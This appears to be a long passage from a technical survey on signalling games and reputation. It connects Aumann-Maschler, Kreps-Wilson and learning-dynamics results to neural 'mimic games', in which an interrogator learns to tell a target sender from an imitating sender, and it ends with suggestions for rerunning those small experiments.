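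Calculating $p_t$ requires knowing the informed player's strategy, which a real interrogator usually doesn't. Renault describes a strategy for the opponent, based on a theorem by David Blackwell, that doesn't require this knowledge. In the first game, the opponent calculates after each round what the average payoff from the moves so far would be if the type were A, and likewise for B. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the amounts by which these averages exceed 1/4, or zero if they don't. The opponent then plays Left with probability $e_B/(e_A + e_B)$, or anything it likes if both are zero. For example, if only A's average is above 1/4, it plays Right, where A's payoff is zero. In the long run this holds both types to an average of 1/4, even if the opponent never learns which type it faces.

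*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the theorem to many other ways of evaluating long-run payoffs, showing that the most the informed player can guarantee is still the concave envelope. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, replaces the single opponent with a series of opponents who each play once. The theorem still holds if these opponents see all past moves, but if they see them imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes earn more. Sorin explains that when moves are hidden, a player can also act on its type without revealing it, provided the opponent can't observe the difference.

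### Imitation that lasts until near the end

In Aumann and Maschler's model the game has no last round that matters. Kreps and Wilson studied what happens when everybody knows when the game will end. With the payoffs of the earlier two-period example, a prior of 0.1 that the firm is committed to fighting rather than strategic, and a long series of rivals, the equilibrium is:

| Rivals still to come | Probability that the firm is committed | Rival's choice | Strategic firm's response to entry |
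| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | Stays out | Fights |
| 4 | 0.1 | Stays out | Fights with probability 7/9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | Enters | Fights with probability 1/3 |
| 2, after one fight | 1/4 | Indifferent | Fights with probability 1/3 |
| 1, after two fights | 1/2 | Indifferent | Shares the market |

In a series of 100 encounters, the first 97 rivals stay out. No fights occur, so rivals learn nothing and the probability of commitment stays at 0.1. Information is revealed only in the last three encounters. The length of this final phase depends on the prior, not the length of the series. Each halving of the prior adds about one encounter, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of commitment keeps rivals out until about ten encounters remain. A companion article, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), reached a similar conclusion.

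A firm cannot maintain a reputation for fighting if its rivals are certain it is not committed to fighting. Reinhard Selten showed that a firm known to be strategic will share the market with the last rival, so it gains nothing by fighting the one before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier rival. An impatient strategic firm also won't imitate a committed one. With these payoffs, it gives in at the first entry if it values the next encounter at less than a third of the current one.

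If imitation lowers the mimic's immediate payoff and the mimic knows when the test will end, an interrogator should expect the most informative behaviour near the end. Adding rounds at the beginning may only lengthen the period in which the two types look alike.

### Why a false reputation wears out

Rivals in this game see every fight. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, which appeared in the journal *Econometrica* in 2004, consider opponents who see only a noisy signal of what the long-lived player did. That player is either a commitment type, which always follows the same rule, or a normal type, which maximises its own payoff. It faces a new opponent in each round of an endless game. They prove that if the player is normal, the probability that opponents assign to the commitment type falls to zero in every Nash equilibrium, under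 three conditions:

1. Every signal is possible after every combination of actions, so no single signal proves a deviation.
2. With enough signals, an opponent could work out any fixed pattern of behaviour from their frequencies.
3. The opponent has a single best reply to the commitment type's behaviour, and that behaviour is not the normal type's best response to this reply in a single round.

Their main example could describe a supplier that does careful or careless work. Careless work always saves the supplier 1, and customers place large orders only if they think careful work is more likely than not. Suppose careful work gets a good review 80% of the time and careless work 40% of the time. A supplier that is careless in one job out of ten then gets good reviews 76% of the time, compared with 80% for the committed type, which is always careful. Customers could not tell the two apart from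 a single review. Even if they knew both suppliers' rates, they would need about 960 reviews on average to move from even odds to 100 to 1 against the occasionally careless supplier being the committed type.

A normal supplier has no lasting incentive to avoid this by always being careful. If customers expected it to be as careful as a committed supplier, they would learn nothing about its type from a bad review. Its reputation would not suffer, so it would have no reason to be careful. More generally, customers' beliefs must eventually settle down, for the reason given above. After that, a single lapse does almost no damage to the supplier's reputation, so the normal type lapses, and customers learn its type from the accumulated lapses.

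Clearer observation can protect a false reputation. If customers saw the work itself, one careless job would prove the supplier's type, and the supplier could lose all future large orders. That threat can keep it careful forever. Even when a reputation does wear out, this can take so long that the reputation is still very valuable. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had shown that a sufficiently patient player earns nearly as much, measured from the start of the game, as if it could commit itself. Cripps and colleagues reconcile the two results by pointing to the order of the limits. For a given prior, a patient enough player profits for a long time, but for any given level of patience the reputation eventually disappears.

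The third condition, a temptation to stop imitating, matters most for mimics. A mimic that can copy the target sender's messages without effort or expense has no such temptation, so the theorem gives no reason to expect its exposure. If imitation is tiring or expensive, the mimic is tempted to stop, as the supplier is.

Reputations can also last if something keeps renewing the uncertainty. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) list several ways this can happen, including types that change over time, opponents with short memories and competition between long-lived players, and add a model in which voters can replace a politician. If incentives are too weak to make opportunists work in every period, every opportunist eventually loses office and voters end up keeping a politician who always works. An interrogator that can dismiss a sender and draw a new one may therefore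 eventually get a reliable sender, even if it can't discipline the others.

### When identities are disclosed

So far, opponents have learned about the type only from the player's own behaviour. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds an external public signal about the firm's type after every encounter in the chain-store game. A strategic firm's reputation then tends to decline whatever it does, so the firm gains less from fighting to protect it. Rivals still stay out in the early part of a long enough game if fighting costs less than a threshold. Above that threshold, this early deterrence fails, and the threshold stays finite however patient the firm is. The outcome approaches Selten's as the signals become perfectly revealing, and Kreps and Wilson's as they become uninformative.

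News that a firm is strategic has to be public to end the firm's reputation. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that a firm can keep its reputation even when every rival knows it is strategic, as long as the rivals are unsure whether the others know.

In the mimic games, disclosure is complete, but the next round brings two new anonymous answers. The hidden fact is therefore new each time, and a mimic that gives itself away in one round starts the next with the odds back at one half. The effect on incentives shows up in Aumann and Maschler's games if chance draws a new type for every round:

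| Game, with equally likely types | Revealing nothing | Revealing everything | Best long-run average, fixed type | Best average, new type each round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First game | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| First game with signs reversed | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Game with three columns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With a new type each round, the informed player can use its information fully every time, because the opponent can't apply what it learns about one type to the next. This removes the reason for concealment that is central to the theory of fixed types.

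Knowledge of how each sender behaves does carry over between rounds. The mimic gets the same labelled examples as the interrogator, along with the interrogator's verdicts. In Leni and colleagues' design, every sender has a critic, a network that estimates how likely a partly written message is to pass for the target sender's. Each critic can train on other players' messages as well as its own sender's, so the mimic can learn which of the target sender's messages succeeded without trying them itself.

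In simple cases, this exchange favours the mimic, which can learn to copy from far less text than the interrogator needs to detect the copy. The target sender in the earlier example writes ones 60% of the time. After seeing 2,400 of its symbols, a mimic can typically estimate that rate to within one percentage point. If the mimic then writes ones 61% of the time, an interrogator that knew both rates exactly would need a message of about 26,000 symbols to be right 95% of the time. This assumes that the mimic can write whatever it has learned, which a small network may not be able to do.

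The target sender could keep changing its messages, but that helps only if the interrogator picks up each change before the mimic does.

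## Learning dynamics: which equilibrium learning agents reach

Equilibrium theory often allows several outcomes in the same game, and it doesn't determine which of them, if any, agents will reach by trial and error. Each agent faces opponents that are learning too, so a change that raised its reward in one batch of rounds may lower it in the next. Garrido-Merchán points out that training an agent on its own rewards is usually justified by treating the other agents as part of a fixed environment, which is correct only while their strategies stay the same. For broad classes of learning rules, theorems also show that agents who adjust without regard to one another's payoffs are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing strategy alone.

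### Why strict equilibria attract learners

Sahitaj and colleagues prove a local result for signalling games. Let $q^*$ be an equilibrium and $q$ the agents' current strategies. For each type and message, $g(q)$ records how much more the sender would earn from that message than from its equilibrium message. It does the same for the receiver's actions. The equilibrium is *variationally stable* if, for every $q$ close to $q^*$ but different from it,

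$$\langle g(q),\, q - q^* \rangle < 0$$

The product on the left multiplies each choice's gain by how much the agent currently overuses that choice, and sums the results. If the sum is negative, the overused choices have lower payoffs on balance. Agents that shift towards choices with higher payoffs then drift back towards $q^*$.

The theorem applies to equilibria in which every available message is sent by at least one type. Such an equilibrium is variationally stable exactly when it is strict. At a strict equilibrium, every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff, and by continuity it still does when the other player's behaviour changes slightly. If a type were indifferent between two messages, it could shift a little probability from one to the other without lowering its payoff, and the sum that defines variational stability would be zero. Since these games have as many types as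 messages, a strict equilibrium that uses every message must be separating. Earlier results then imply that two standard learning algorithms converge to it from any starting point close enough.

How close is close enough depends on the payoffs. The guaranteed radius is

$$\frac{\delta}{2L}, \qquad L = \max\left\{\bar u_S,\ \frac{2\,\bar u_R}{\pi_{\min}}\right\}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest loss from any deviation, $\bar u_S$ and $\bar u_R$ are the most that a change in the receiver's action can alter each player's payoff, and $\pi_{\min}$ is the prior of the rarest type. Suppose a sender earns 2 for a message that matches its type, a receiver earns 2 for naming the type, and two types are equally common. Then $\delta = 2$, $L = 8$ and the radius is 1/8. In practice, the probabilities of a wrong choice, one for each type and one for each message, must add up to less than 6.25%. If the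 rarer type has a prior of 10%, they must add up to less than 1.25%.

This guarantee is very conservative. When Sahitaj and colleagues ran four algorithms on a game with these payoffs and equally common types, all 200 runs from random starting points reached the separating equilibrium.

They also explain why the standard proof of convergence from any starting point fails. In their example a sender earns 1.5 for a truthful message and another 1 if the receiver names its type, so truth is always its best choice. But suppose both types start by sending the wrong message and the receiver has learned to read the messages in reverse. Each type would gain 0.5 by becoming truthful, while the receiver would lose 1 after each message by reading it literally. On balance the payoffs push the pair away from the truthful equilibrium. For games in which truth is the sender's best choice whatever the receiver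 does, Sahitaj and colleagues prove a different global result: the average of play over time converges to the separating equilibrium from any start, provided that both agents use algorithms that keep a certain measure of regret low. (Regret is the reward an agent missed by not using a better rule throughout.)

If the mimic can copy every message without penalty, the game has no separating equilibrium for learners to reach, so none of this helps the interrogator.

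### Four algorithms in games with pure equilibria

The experiments cover seven families of games with two types, two messages and two actions, and test one game from each family with four algorithms:

- Projected gradient ascent raises the probability of each choice in proportion to its payoff, then corrects the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
- Online mirror ascent multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the payoff.
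- Optimistic mirror ascent adds an extra step, on the assumption that the next round's payoffs will resemble this round's.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training neural networks, learns from the rewards in 512 sampled plays per round.

The first three algorithms receive the exact expected payoff of every option, including messages that nobody sends. Each algorithm ran 50 times from strategies near a chosen equilibrium and 50 times from random strategies. A run succeeded if it ended within 0.01 of an equilibrium listed for that game. For the six games that have equilibria without mixing, the success rates from random starts were as follows, with the median number of rounds in brackets.

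| Equilibria in the game | Projected gradient | Mirror | Optimistic mirror | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One separating | 100% (4) | 100% (5) | 100% (4) | 100% (11) |
| One pooling (two games) | 100% (8 to 9.5) | 100% (13) | 100% (11 to 12) | 100% (20 to 21) |
| Two separating | 100% (6) | 100% (7) | 100% (6) | 100% (10) |
| One pooling, one separating | 100% (4) | 100% (6) | 100% (5) | 100% (15) |
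| Several pooling | 82% (10) | 82% (16) | 84% (17.5) | 98% (16) |

A PPO round involves far more computation than a round of the other algorithms, so the last column can't be compared with the others on speed. When they started near the equilibrium, the algorithms needed only one to five rounds to reach it in the first four rows, and only one run, using PPO, failed. With four types, four messages and four actions, all the algorithms still reached a unique separating equilibrium in every run, at a median of 5 to 17 rounds from random starts.

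The game with both a pooling and a separating equilibrium is a version of Spence's job market. Employers pay a wage of 2 or 0, a certificate costs high types 1 and low types 3, and 60% of workers are high types. The starting point decides the outcome, whichever algorithm the agents use, and the payoffs suggest why. Low types soon give up the certificate, because it costs more than it could earn them. If fewer than a third of high types then have one, most workers without a certificate are high types, so employers do best to pay them 2 and high types gain nothing from a certificate. If more than a third have one, employers do best to pay uncertified workers nothing, and high types need the certificate to earn a wage. Pooling pays both types more than separation does, but learners that start above the threshold won't reach it.

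The game with several pooling equilibria is the closest of the seven to a mimic game with free messages. Both types earn 1 if the receiver takes the action that suits the more common type, whichever message they send. When started near one of the pooling equilibria, the first three algorithms succeeded in only 48% to 56% of runs. Sahitaj and colleagues suggest that the rest got stuck near a boundary that isn't an equilibrium. But the average distances imply that the failed runs ended only about 0.04 from a listed equilibrium, and many had probably reached an unlisted one. Once the receiver responds to either message with the action both types want, neither type has any reason to change, even if it still sends the second message a few percent of the time. The two types may then send each message at slightly different rates without changing the receiver's action.

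The convergence to pooling is an experimental finding, because the theorem doesn't cover equilibria that leave a message unused, as pooling does. The first three algorithms also needed a rule for what the receiver believes after a message with zero probability, and Sahitaj and colleagues had it keep its prior. A different rule might change which pooling equilibria survive. The researchers also used the step sizes that had worked best in earlier tests, so success rates could be lower with less careful tuning.

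### Cheap talk when interests partly agree

Between full agreement and full conflict, learners can reveal part of what they know. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, studied this with a well-known cheap-talk game by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. The sender's type $\theta$ is one of six numbers from 0 to 1, spaced 0.2 apart. It sends one of six free messages, and the receiver picks an action $a$ from eleven numbers between 0 and 1. Their payoffs are

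$$u_R = -(a - \theta)^2, \qquad u_S = -(a - \theta - b)^2$$

so the receiver wants to match the type and the sender wants an action higher by the bias $b$. Full revelation is an equilibrium up to $b = 0.1$. Beyond that, a sender would rather pass for the next type up, because an action 0.2 above its true type is closer to what it wants than the truth is.

Each agent keeps a table of estimated values. The sender's table has a value for each message given the type, and the receiver's has a value for each action given the message. An agent usually picks the option with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others, less often as training goes on. After each round it moves the estimate for the option it used a tenth of the way towards the reward it got. The agents remember nothing else about past rounds, so they cannot build reputations. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of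 101 levels of bias.

Play nearly always settled at or very close to an equilibrium, and the messages carried less information as the bias grew:

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | What the learners reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost 0 | Full revelation | Full revelation |
| Up to 0.1 | Full revelation | Less and less informative equilibria |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Partial revelation | The most informative equilibrium or the next one down |
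| Above 0.3 | Babbling | Babbling |

So conflict of interest reduces communication at a smaller bias than equilibrium requires. At a bias of about 0.05, full revelation is still an equilibrium, but the learners had already dropped to the level of partial revelation that is the best possible in equilibrium above 0.1. More exploration during training brought them closer to the most informative equilibrium. Raising the number of available messages from six to nine slowed learning but didn't change the outcome. Cutting it to three made a difference only when the agents would otherwise have used more than three.

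The receiver can also end up worse off than if it had ignored the messages. This happened when low types outnumbered high types, and the sender gained from it. Condorelli and Furlan have no firm explanation but suspect it happens because the receiver sometimes has several equally good actions. A mimic game with free messages belongs at the end of the table with the babbling equilibria.

### How agents with the same interests get stuck

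Even a target sender and an interrogator that want the same thing can fail to find a useful code. The simplest model of this uses urns. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes a version in which the sender has one urn for each state of the world, with balls that stand for messages, and the receiver (here, the interrogator) has one urn for each message, with balls that stand for actions. Each draws a ball at random from the relevant urn. If the action fits the state, each puts its ball back and adds another of the same kind, which makes the same choice more likely next time.

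With two states, two messages and one ball of each kind per urn, the first round succeeds half the time. A single success raises the chance for the next round to 51.4%. An earlier proof showed that when the two states are equally common, such small gains always accumulate into a perfect code. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) set out to generalise this result in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*. They show that with more states and messages the success rate still rises on average, but the process can settle on an imperfect code with positive probability. Suppose that with three states the sender uses message *a* for states 1 and 2, and either *b* or *c* for state 3. The receiver then guesses at random between states 1 and 2 after *a*, and is right two thirds of the time overall. A better code would use *c* for state 2, but the receiver answers *c* with "state 3", so sending *c* in state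 2 almost never earns a reward.

Unequal priors create another trap. If one state holds 90% of the time, a receiver that ignores the messages and always guesses that state is right 90% of the time. It gains from attending to a message only if the sender uses that message more than nine times as often in the rare state as in the common one. Until then, the receiver's behaviour gives the sender no reason to reserve the message for the rare state. An interrogator that rarely meets a target sender may likewise give honest target senders no reason to send a distinguishing message.

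Evolutionary models give similar results. They often use replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average. Jaeger (2008) studied games in which interests coincide, messages differ in cost and some events are more frequent than others. The stable states are those that reliably communicate as many events as possible, but a sizeable set of starting points leads to worse states.

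Errors can free a population from such a trap. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* reviews a model in which good communicators have more children and the children learn their parents' signals imperfectly. Many populations got stuck with one signal for several meanings, but fewer did as learning errors became more frequent. Forgetting can have the same effect in urn models. If old balls gradually disappear, chance will eventually eliminate *b* or *c* as a message for state 3. The receiver also gradually stops answering that message with "state 3", so the message becomes available for state 1 or 2. In simulations, urn learners with forgetting escape the trap.

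Longer messages make the search harder for learners of this kind. Freeborn shows that the standard receiver treats each combination of symbols as a separate signal, so it can't use what it knows about one part when another part is new. An interrogator that learned this way would have to learn every string from scratch, so a target sender could have a message that no mimic can forge and still gain nothing from it for a long time.

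### Who tries the unused messages

Learning can test the beliefs behind a pooling equilibrium only if some sender tries an off-path message. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, ask which type is likelier to do so. In their introductory example, a sender can stay out and get 0, or enter and wait for the receiver's response:

| | Receiver accepts | Receiver rejects |
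| --- | --- | --- |
| High type enters | 2 | −2 |
| Low type enters | 1 | −3 |

The types are equally common, and the receiver wants to accept if the chance of a high type is above one third. In one equilibrium, both types stay out because the receiver would assume any entrant is a low type. The intuitive criterion doesn't rule out this equilibrium, since a low type could also gain by entering.

Suppose both types begin by thinking that rejection is more likely than acceptance. If they care only about the current round, they stay out forever and learn nothing about the receiver. A patient sender will risk some rejections, because learning that the receiver accepts would benefit it in every later round. The high type earns 1 more than the low type from entering, whatever the response, so after the same experience it never gives up sooner. The receiver therefore meets at least as many high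 entrants as low ones and eventually learns to accept them, and the equilibrium in which both types stay out disappears. With one set of starting beliefs, this happens if senders value the next round at 92% or more of the current one.

Fudenberg and He prove a general version for large populations of patient, long-lived agents. They call type A more compatible with a message than type B if the message is strictly best for A whenever it is at least as good as any alternative for B. Type A then sends the message at least as often as type B, so receivers who see it don't lower their estimate of A's probability. In the beer-and-quiche game, this eliminates the equilibrium in which everyone eats quiche. In a follow-up paper, they restrict agents' initial beliefs to fit what the agents know about one another's payoffs, and derive a similar condition that every outcome of patient learning must satisfy.

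In a mimic game, if sending an unused message directly reduces the target sender's payoff less than the mimic's, patient target senders will try it at least as often, and an interrogator will learn to treat it as a good sign. If messages don't directly affect payoffs and both types value acceptance equally, neither type is more compatible with any message, and this argument doesn't limit what the interrogator may come to believe. Trained agents tend to explore at random instead of planning experiments, so they may not behave like the theory's patient senders. The impatient trap couldn't arise for the first three algorithms in Sahitaj and colleagues' experiments, because those algorithms had access to the payoffs of unused messages without having to send them.

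### Why opposed interests produce cycles

Learners stay at a strict equilibrium because any player who switches strategy alone earns less. When two players have directly opposed interests, the game may have no strict equilibrium. Suppose a mimic writes in style *a* or style *b*, and the interrogator has time to check for only one of them. The interrogator earns 1 if it checks the right style and catches the mimic; otherwise the mimic earns 1. This is the game of matching pennies. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses either style with equal probability, and the interrogator catches the mimic half the time.

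Let $x$ be the probability that the mimic writes in style *a* and $y$ the probability that the interrogator checks for it. If both follow their payoffs with the same moderate step size, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \tfrac12\left(y_t - \tfrac12\right), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \tfrac12\left(x_t - \tfrac12\right)$$

The first three columns of percentages below show the results of these rules when the mimic starts out slightly favouring *a*. The last column shows the catch rate if both players instead use an optimistic rule, which replaces the latest payoff difference with twice that difference minus the previous one.

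| Round | Mimic writes *a* | Interrogator checks *a* | Mimic caught | Mimic caught, optimistic rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 70% | 56% | 54% |
| 5 | 26% | 76% | 38% | 51% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 54% | 50% |
| 9 | 22% | 3% | 76% | 50% |

The interrogator checks *a* more often because the mimic favours it. The mimic then moves to *b*, but the interrogator keeps checking *a* for a while, so the catch rate falls to 38%. By round 9 the interrogator has caught up, and the mimic is only starting to move back. Under the simple rule, the players' distance from equilibrium grows by about 12% each round until the probabilities reach their limits. Smaller steps slow this growth but never make the players converge. Under the optimistic rule, each player anticipates where the opponent is going, and by round 9 both are within about 6 percentage points of equilibrium.

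A similar chase can arise between a target sender and a mimic, because the target gains by leaving a style that the mimic has copied, and the mimic gains by copying the target's new style.

Semi-separating equilibria have the same weakness, since they depend on players being indifferent. The seventh game in Sahitaj and colleagues' experiments is a version of Kreps and Wilson's reputation game in which 60% of firms are strategic. In equilibrium, a strategic firm fights two thirds of the time, and after a fight the rival stays two thirds of the time. If the firm fights more often, the rival does better by staying, which makes fighting unprofitable. The firm then fights less, so the rival treats a fight as stronger evidence that the firm isn't strategic and leaves, which makes fighting profitable again.

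Projected gradient ascent, ordinary mirror ascent and PPO never reached this equilibrium, and most of their runs were still moving when training ended. Optimistic mirror ascent reached it every time, after a median of 40.5 rounds from nearby starts and 70 from random ones. With four types it was again the only algorithm to succeed, but it was much slower. From nearby starts it took between 6,033 and 10,630 rounds. From random starts, 82% of runs reached the equilibrium within 12,000 rounds, and half of all runs did so in fewer than 400. The remaining 18% ended far from it.

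### Partly honest signals in evolution

The simulations above suggest that semi-separating play is fragile, but biologists have argued that it may be common in nature. Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger proposed that many animal signals are partly honest. Biologists call partly honest signalling a hybrid equilibrium, and it has the same structure as the semi-separating equilibrium in the small game above.

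Fully honest costly signalling may be hard to evolve. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* tested this in the Sir Philip Sidney game, where an animal that may be thirsty can send a costly signal of need to a relative that has water. It tried 1,000 random starting populations in each of 1,000 random versions of the game in which honest costly signalling is an equilibrium. In almost half of the versions, hardly any starting populations evolved honest signalling. Wagner reports in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* that separating equilibria are also unlikely to emerge in Spence's education game, and that partly informative mixtures are important.

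This is consistent with the finding that strict separating equilibria attract learners, because an equilibrium can attract all learners that start near it and still be reached from few starting points overall. In the version of Spence's game they tested, Sahitaj and colleagues counted a run as a success whether it ended in pooling or separation, so the 100% success rate doesn't show that separation is likely.

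The evidence on hybrid equilibria is harder to reconcile. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, simulated populations of individual animals with random variation and found that hybrid equilibria can evolve and remain stable over a range of signal costs. The learning experiments may differ partly because they define stability differently. Under replicator dynamics, the strategies of dishonest signallers and receivers in the earlier small game cycle around the equilibrium, as in matching pennies, and can do so indefinitely without coming within 0.01 of it. A test of convergence would record this as a failure, even though a biologist might reasonably call the population's behaviour partly honest.

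In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) found hardly any signalling among reinforcement learners playing the Sir Philip Sidney game. In most cases, the donor learned to give water without waiting for a signal. But in the runs they present, the other animal was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so the donor had nothing to learn from a signal. The results are therefore little evidence of whether learners would separate types that were hidden.

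### Reading an interrogator's accuracy during training

When play cycles, the interrogator's accuracy at one moment can be misleading. In the matching-pennies example, the catch rate ranges from 38% to 76% within nine rounds, although the equilibrium rate is 50%. An observer might conclude that the mimic had won if training stopped at round 5, or that the interrogator could identify the mimic if training stopped at round 9. A catch rate of 50% does not prove that the players have reached equilibrium either. The rate is exactly 50% at round 0, but the interrogator could raise it to 70% by always checking for *a*.

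Averaging accuracy over several cycles helps, but a slow cycle can last longer than a training run. A more direct check is to calculate how much each player could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs fixed, as Condorelli and Furlan did with their agents. In round 9 the interrogator could raise its catch rate only from 76% to 78%, while the mimic could cut that rate to 3% by always writing in style *a*. The high accuracy therefore depends on the mimic not having responded yet.

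Experimenters usually can't calculate the exact best response when the agents are neural networks. They can instead freeze the trained agents and train a new mimic against the old interrogator, or a new interrogator against the old senders. If the new agent does much better than the one it replaced, the original agents were not at an equilibrium. A small improvement is weaker evidence that they were at one, because the new network may have failed to find a better strategy.

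## Experiments with trained neural agents: the Seq2Seq mimic games

Leni and colleagues tested the theory on neural networks that had to learn everything about the game from its rewards. All seven experiments use the same three players: an interrogator, a target sender (blue) and a mimic (red). The experiments differ in how long a message each sender may write, how large its network is, and whether the interrogator may ask a question.

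### How the agents work and learn

Each sender has an actor network that writes messages and a critic network that evaluates them. The actor is a sequence-to-sequence (Seq2Seq) model. Its encoder reads the interrogator's question one symbol at a time and compresses it into a short list of numbers, which its decoder turns into an answer, also one symbol at a time. Both use gated recurrent units, which carry a small memory from each symbol to the next and learn what to keep in it. The number of hidden units is the number of values this memory holds. At each step, the decoder gives a probability for every symbol in the alphabet, including a marker that ends the message.

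The critic reads the question and a partly written answer. For each possible next symbol, it estimates how likely the finished answer is to pass for blue's. The interrogator also has an actor and a critic, but its actor has two outputs, one that writes the question and one that classifies the answers. Its critic estimates how likely that classification is to be correct.

Training repeats three steps:

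1. The agents play a batch of rounds, and all of them see the questions, answers, true sources and verdicts.
2. The interrogator's classifier trains on complete answers, and the critics train on partial ones. A sender's critic learns to predict 1 at every step of a message that the interrogator took for blue's, and 0 at every step of any other message.
3. The actors write new messages and adjust their probabilities to raise their critics' estimates.

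For a message $m$, a sender's actor tries to raise

$$\sum_k \sum_s \pi(s \mid m_{1:k-1})\, Q(m_{1:k-1}, s)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the actor gives to symbol $s$ after the first $k-1$ symbols, and $Q$ is the critic's estimate for that symbol. (As printed, the classifier's training target is whether the interrogator guessed right, not whether the source was blue. A classifier could not learn the probability of blue that way, so this is probably a slip in the notation.)

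Blue and red therefore both train to get the verdict "blue". The procedure includes no instruction for red to imitate or for blue to stand out. Any difference in their behaviour must come from their limits, their random starting weights and the labels given to the classifier.

The procedure also favours fixed messages. The sum is linear in the probabilities, so an actor does best by always choosing the symbol that its critic rates highest. The same applies to the interrogator's questions.

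### The seven outcomes

The interrogator had eight hidden units in every experiment.

| Experiment | Questions | Blue's length limit | Red's length limit | Blue's hidden units | Red's hidden units | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Pooling |
| 2 | No | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 | Separating |
| 3 | No | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | Pooling |
| 4 | Yes | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | Separating |
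| 5 | Yes | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | Pooling |
| 6 | Yes | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | Pooling |
| 7 | Yes | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | Pooling |

Leni and colleagues treat the first experiment as a basic check, since an interrogator shouldn't be able to tell identical agents apart. But two networks with identical settings and different starting weights will write slightly different messages, and red has to learn to remove the difference. Pooling in this experiment means either that red did so or that the interrogator didn't detect the difference.

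### Length limits

When blue could write up to six symbols and red up to five, the interrogator learned to tell them apart. Theory predicts this when only the target sender can send certain messages. Even with only two symbols besides the end marker, blue can send 64 six-symbol messages that red cannot, in addition to the 63 shorter messages that both can send.

Blue doesn't have to search for this advantage either. An untrained sender that chose at random among ten symbols and an end marker would reach six symbols 56% of the time, or 9% of the time with two symbols and an end marker. Either way, the interrogator soon sees six-symbol messages, always with the label "blue", so it doesn't form the off-path beliefs that can sustain pooling in theory.

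This separating equilibrium isn't strict, because red is rejected whatever it sends, so no message is better for it than another. The convergence theorem for strict equilibria therefore doesn't apply. But drift in red's messages can't disrupt the equilibrium, because it never produces a sixth symbol.

With the limits reversed, the outcome was pooling. Red could send everything blue could, so the copying argument applies, but red still had to learn not to use its sixth symbol. The previous result shows that an interrogator of this size can detect a difference of one symbol in length, so red must have largely stopped writing six-symbol messages. The interrogator could still have missed smaller differences between the senders.

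### Why four hidden units gave the mimic away

The 8-against-4 result is harder to explain. Both senders could write up to eight symbols, so the rules allowed red to copy blue, and the copying argument predicts pooling. Leni and colleagues had expected the interrogator to vary its questions, but it and blue both settled on fixed sequences. Red could not reproduce blue's constant output because each training update disturbed what its small network had already learned. Its answers kept changing, which allowed the interrogator to identify it.

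It seems more likely that red's updates were too large for such a small network than that no network with four hidden units could write blue's answer. An answer that repeats one symbol eight times needs no memory, and four continuous values should be enough to keep track of eight positions. Blue's answer also stayed the same, so red had a fixed target to learn. If the updates were too large, smaller ones would have let red catch up, and the separation would have disappeared. If no network of that size could write the answer, the separation would be a genuine equilibrium, with network size limiting red much as a length limit does.

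The reverse experiment, in which blue had four hidden units and red had eight, raises another doubt. If having four units makes a sender erratic, blue should have been erratic, and the interrogator could have recognised it by that. Yet the outcome was pooling. Leni and colleagues expected this, reasoning that red could mimic blue without using its extra capacity. But red would then have had to learn to be erratic in the same way as blue. It may have done so, since it saw all of blue's messages. Or the interrogator may have failed to learn that it should now accept the erratic sender.

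The separation vanished when blue had 16 hidden units and red had 8, so a two-to-one advantage isn't enough by itself. Eight units may be enough to copy blue, or the interrogator may have been too weak to tell the two apart. It had eight units in both games, which made it twice red's size in the 8-against-4 game but only equal to red and half the size of blue here. The theorem about bounded discriminators shows that a small interrogator can miss large differences.

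It is also unclear whether questions made any difference, because every experiment with unequal networks allowed them. In the 8-against-4 game, the interrogator came to ask the same question every time, so red would have needed to learn only one good answer.

### A rerun that would settle the doubts

Leni and colleagues describe each outcome with a single word. They don't report the interrogator's accuracy, the number of runs or any learning curves. They also leave out the alphabet size, the number of rounds per batch and the question length. "Pooling" could therefore describe an interrogator that was right 50% or 55% of the time. A separating outcome could come from one lucky set of starting weights, or from one phase of a cycle.

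A rerun would take little compute because the networks are tiny. Each setting should have many runs with different random seeds. If all 30 runs of a setting separated, the experimenter could be about 95% confident that fewer than one run in ten would pool.

After training, the experimenter should freeze both senders and train new interrogators on their messages, with perhaps 8, 32 and 128 hidden units. About 1,100 test messages are enough to distinguish 55% accuracy from 50% with a 5% risk of error in each direction. If the larger interrogators can tell the senders apart when the original one could not, the original outcome was not strictly pooling.

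With a two-symbol alphabet, the experimenter could even calculate the interrogator's best possible accuracy exactly. There are only 511 messages of up to eight symbols, and each sender's network determines the probability of every one for any given question. These probabilities give the total variation distance between the senders' message distributions, which determines that accuracy.

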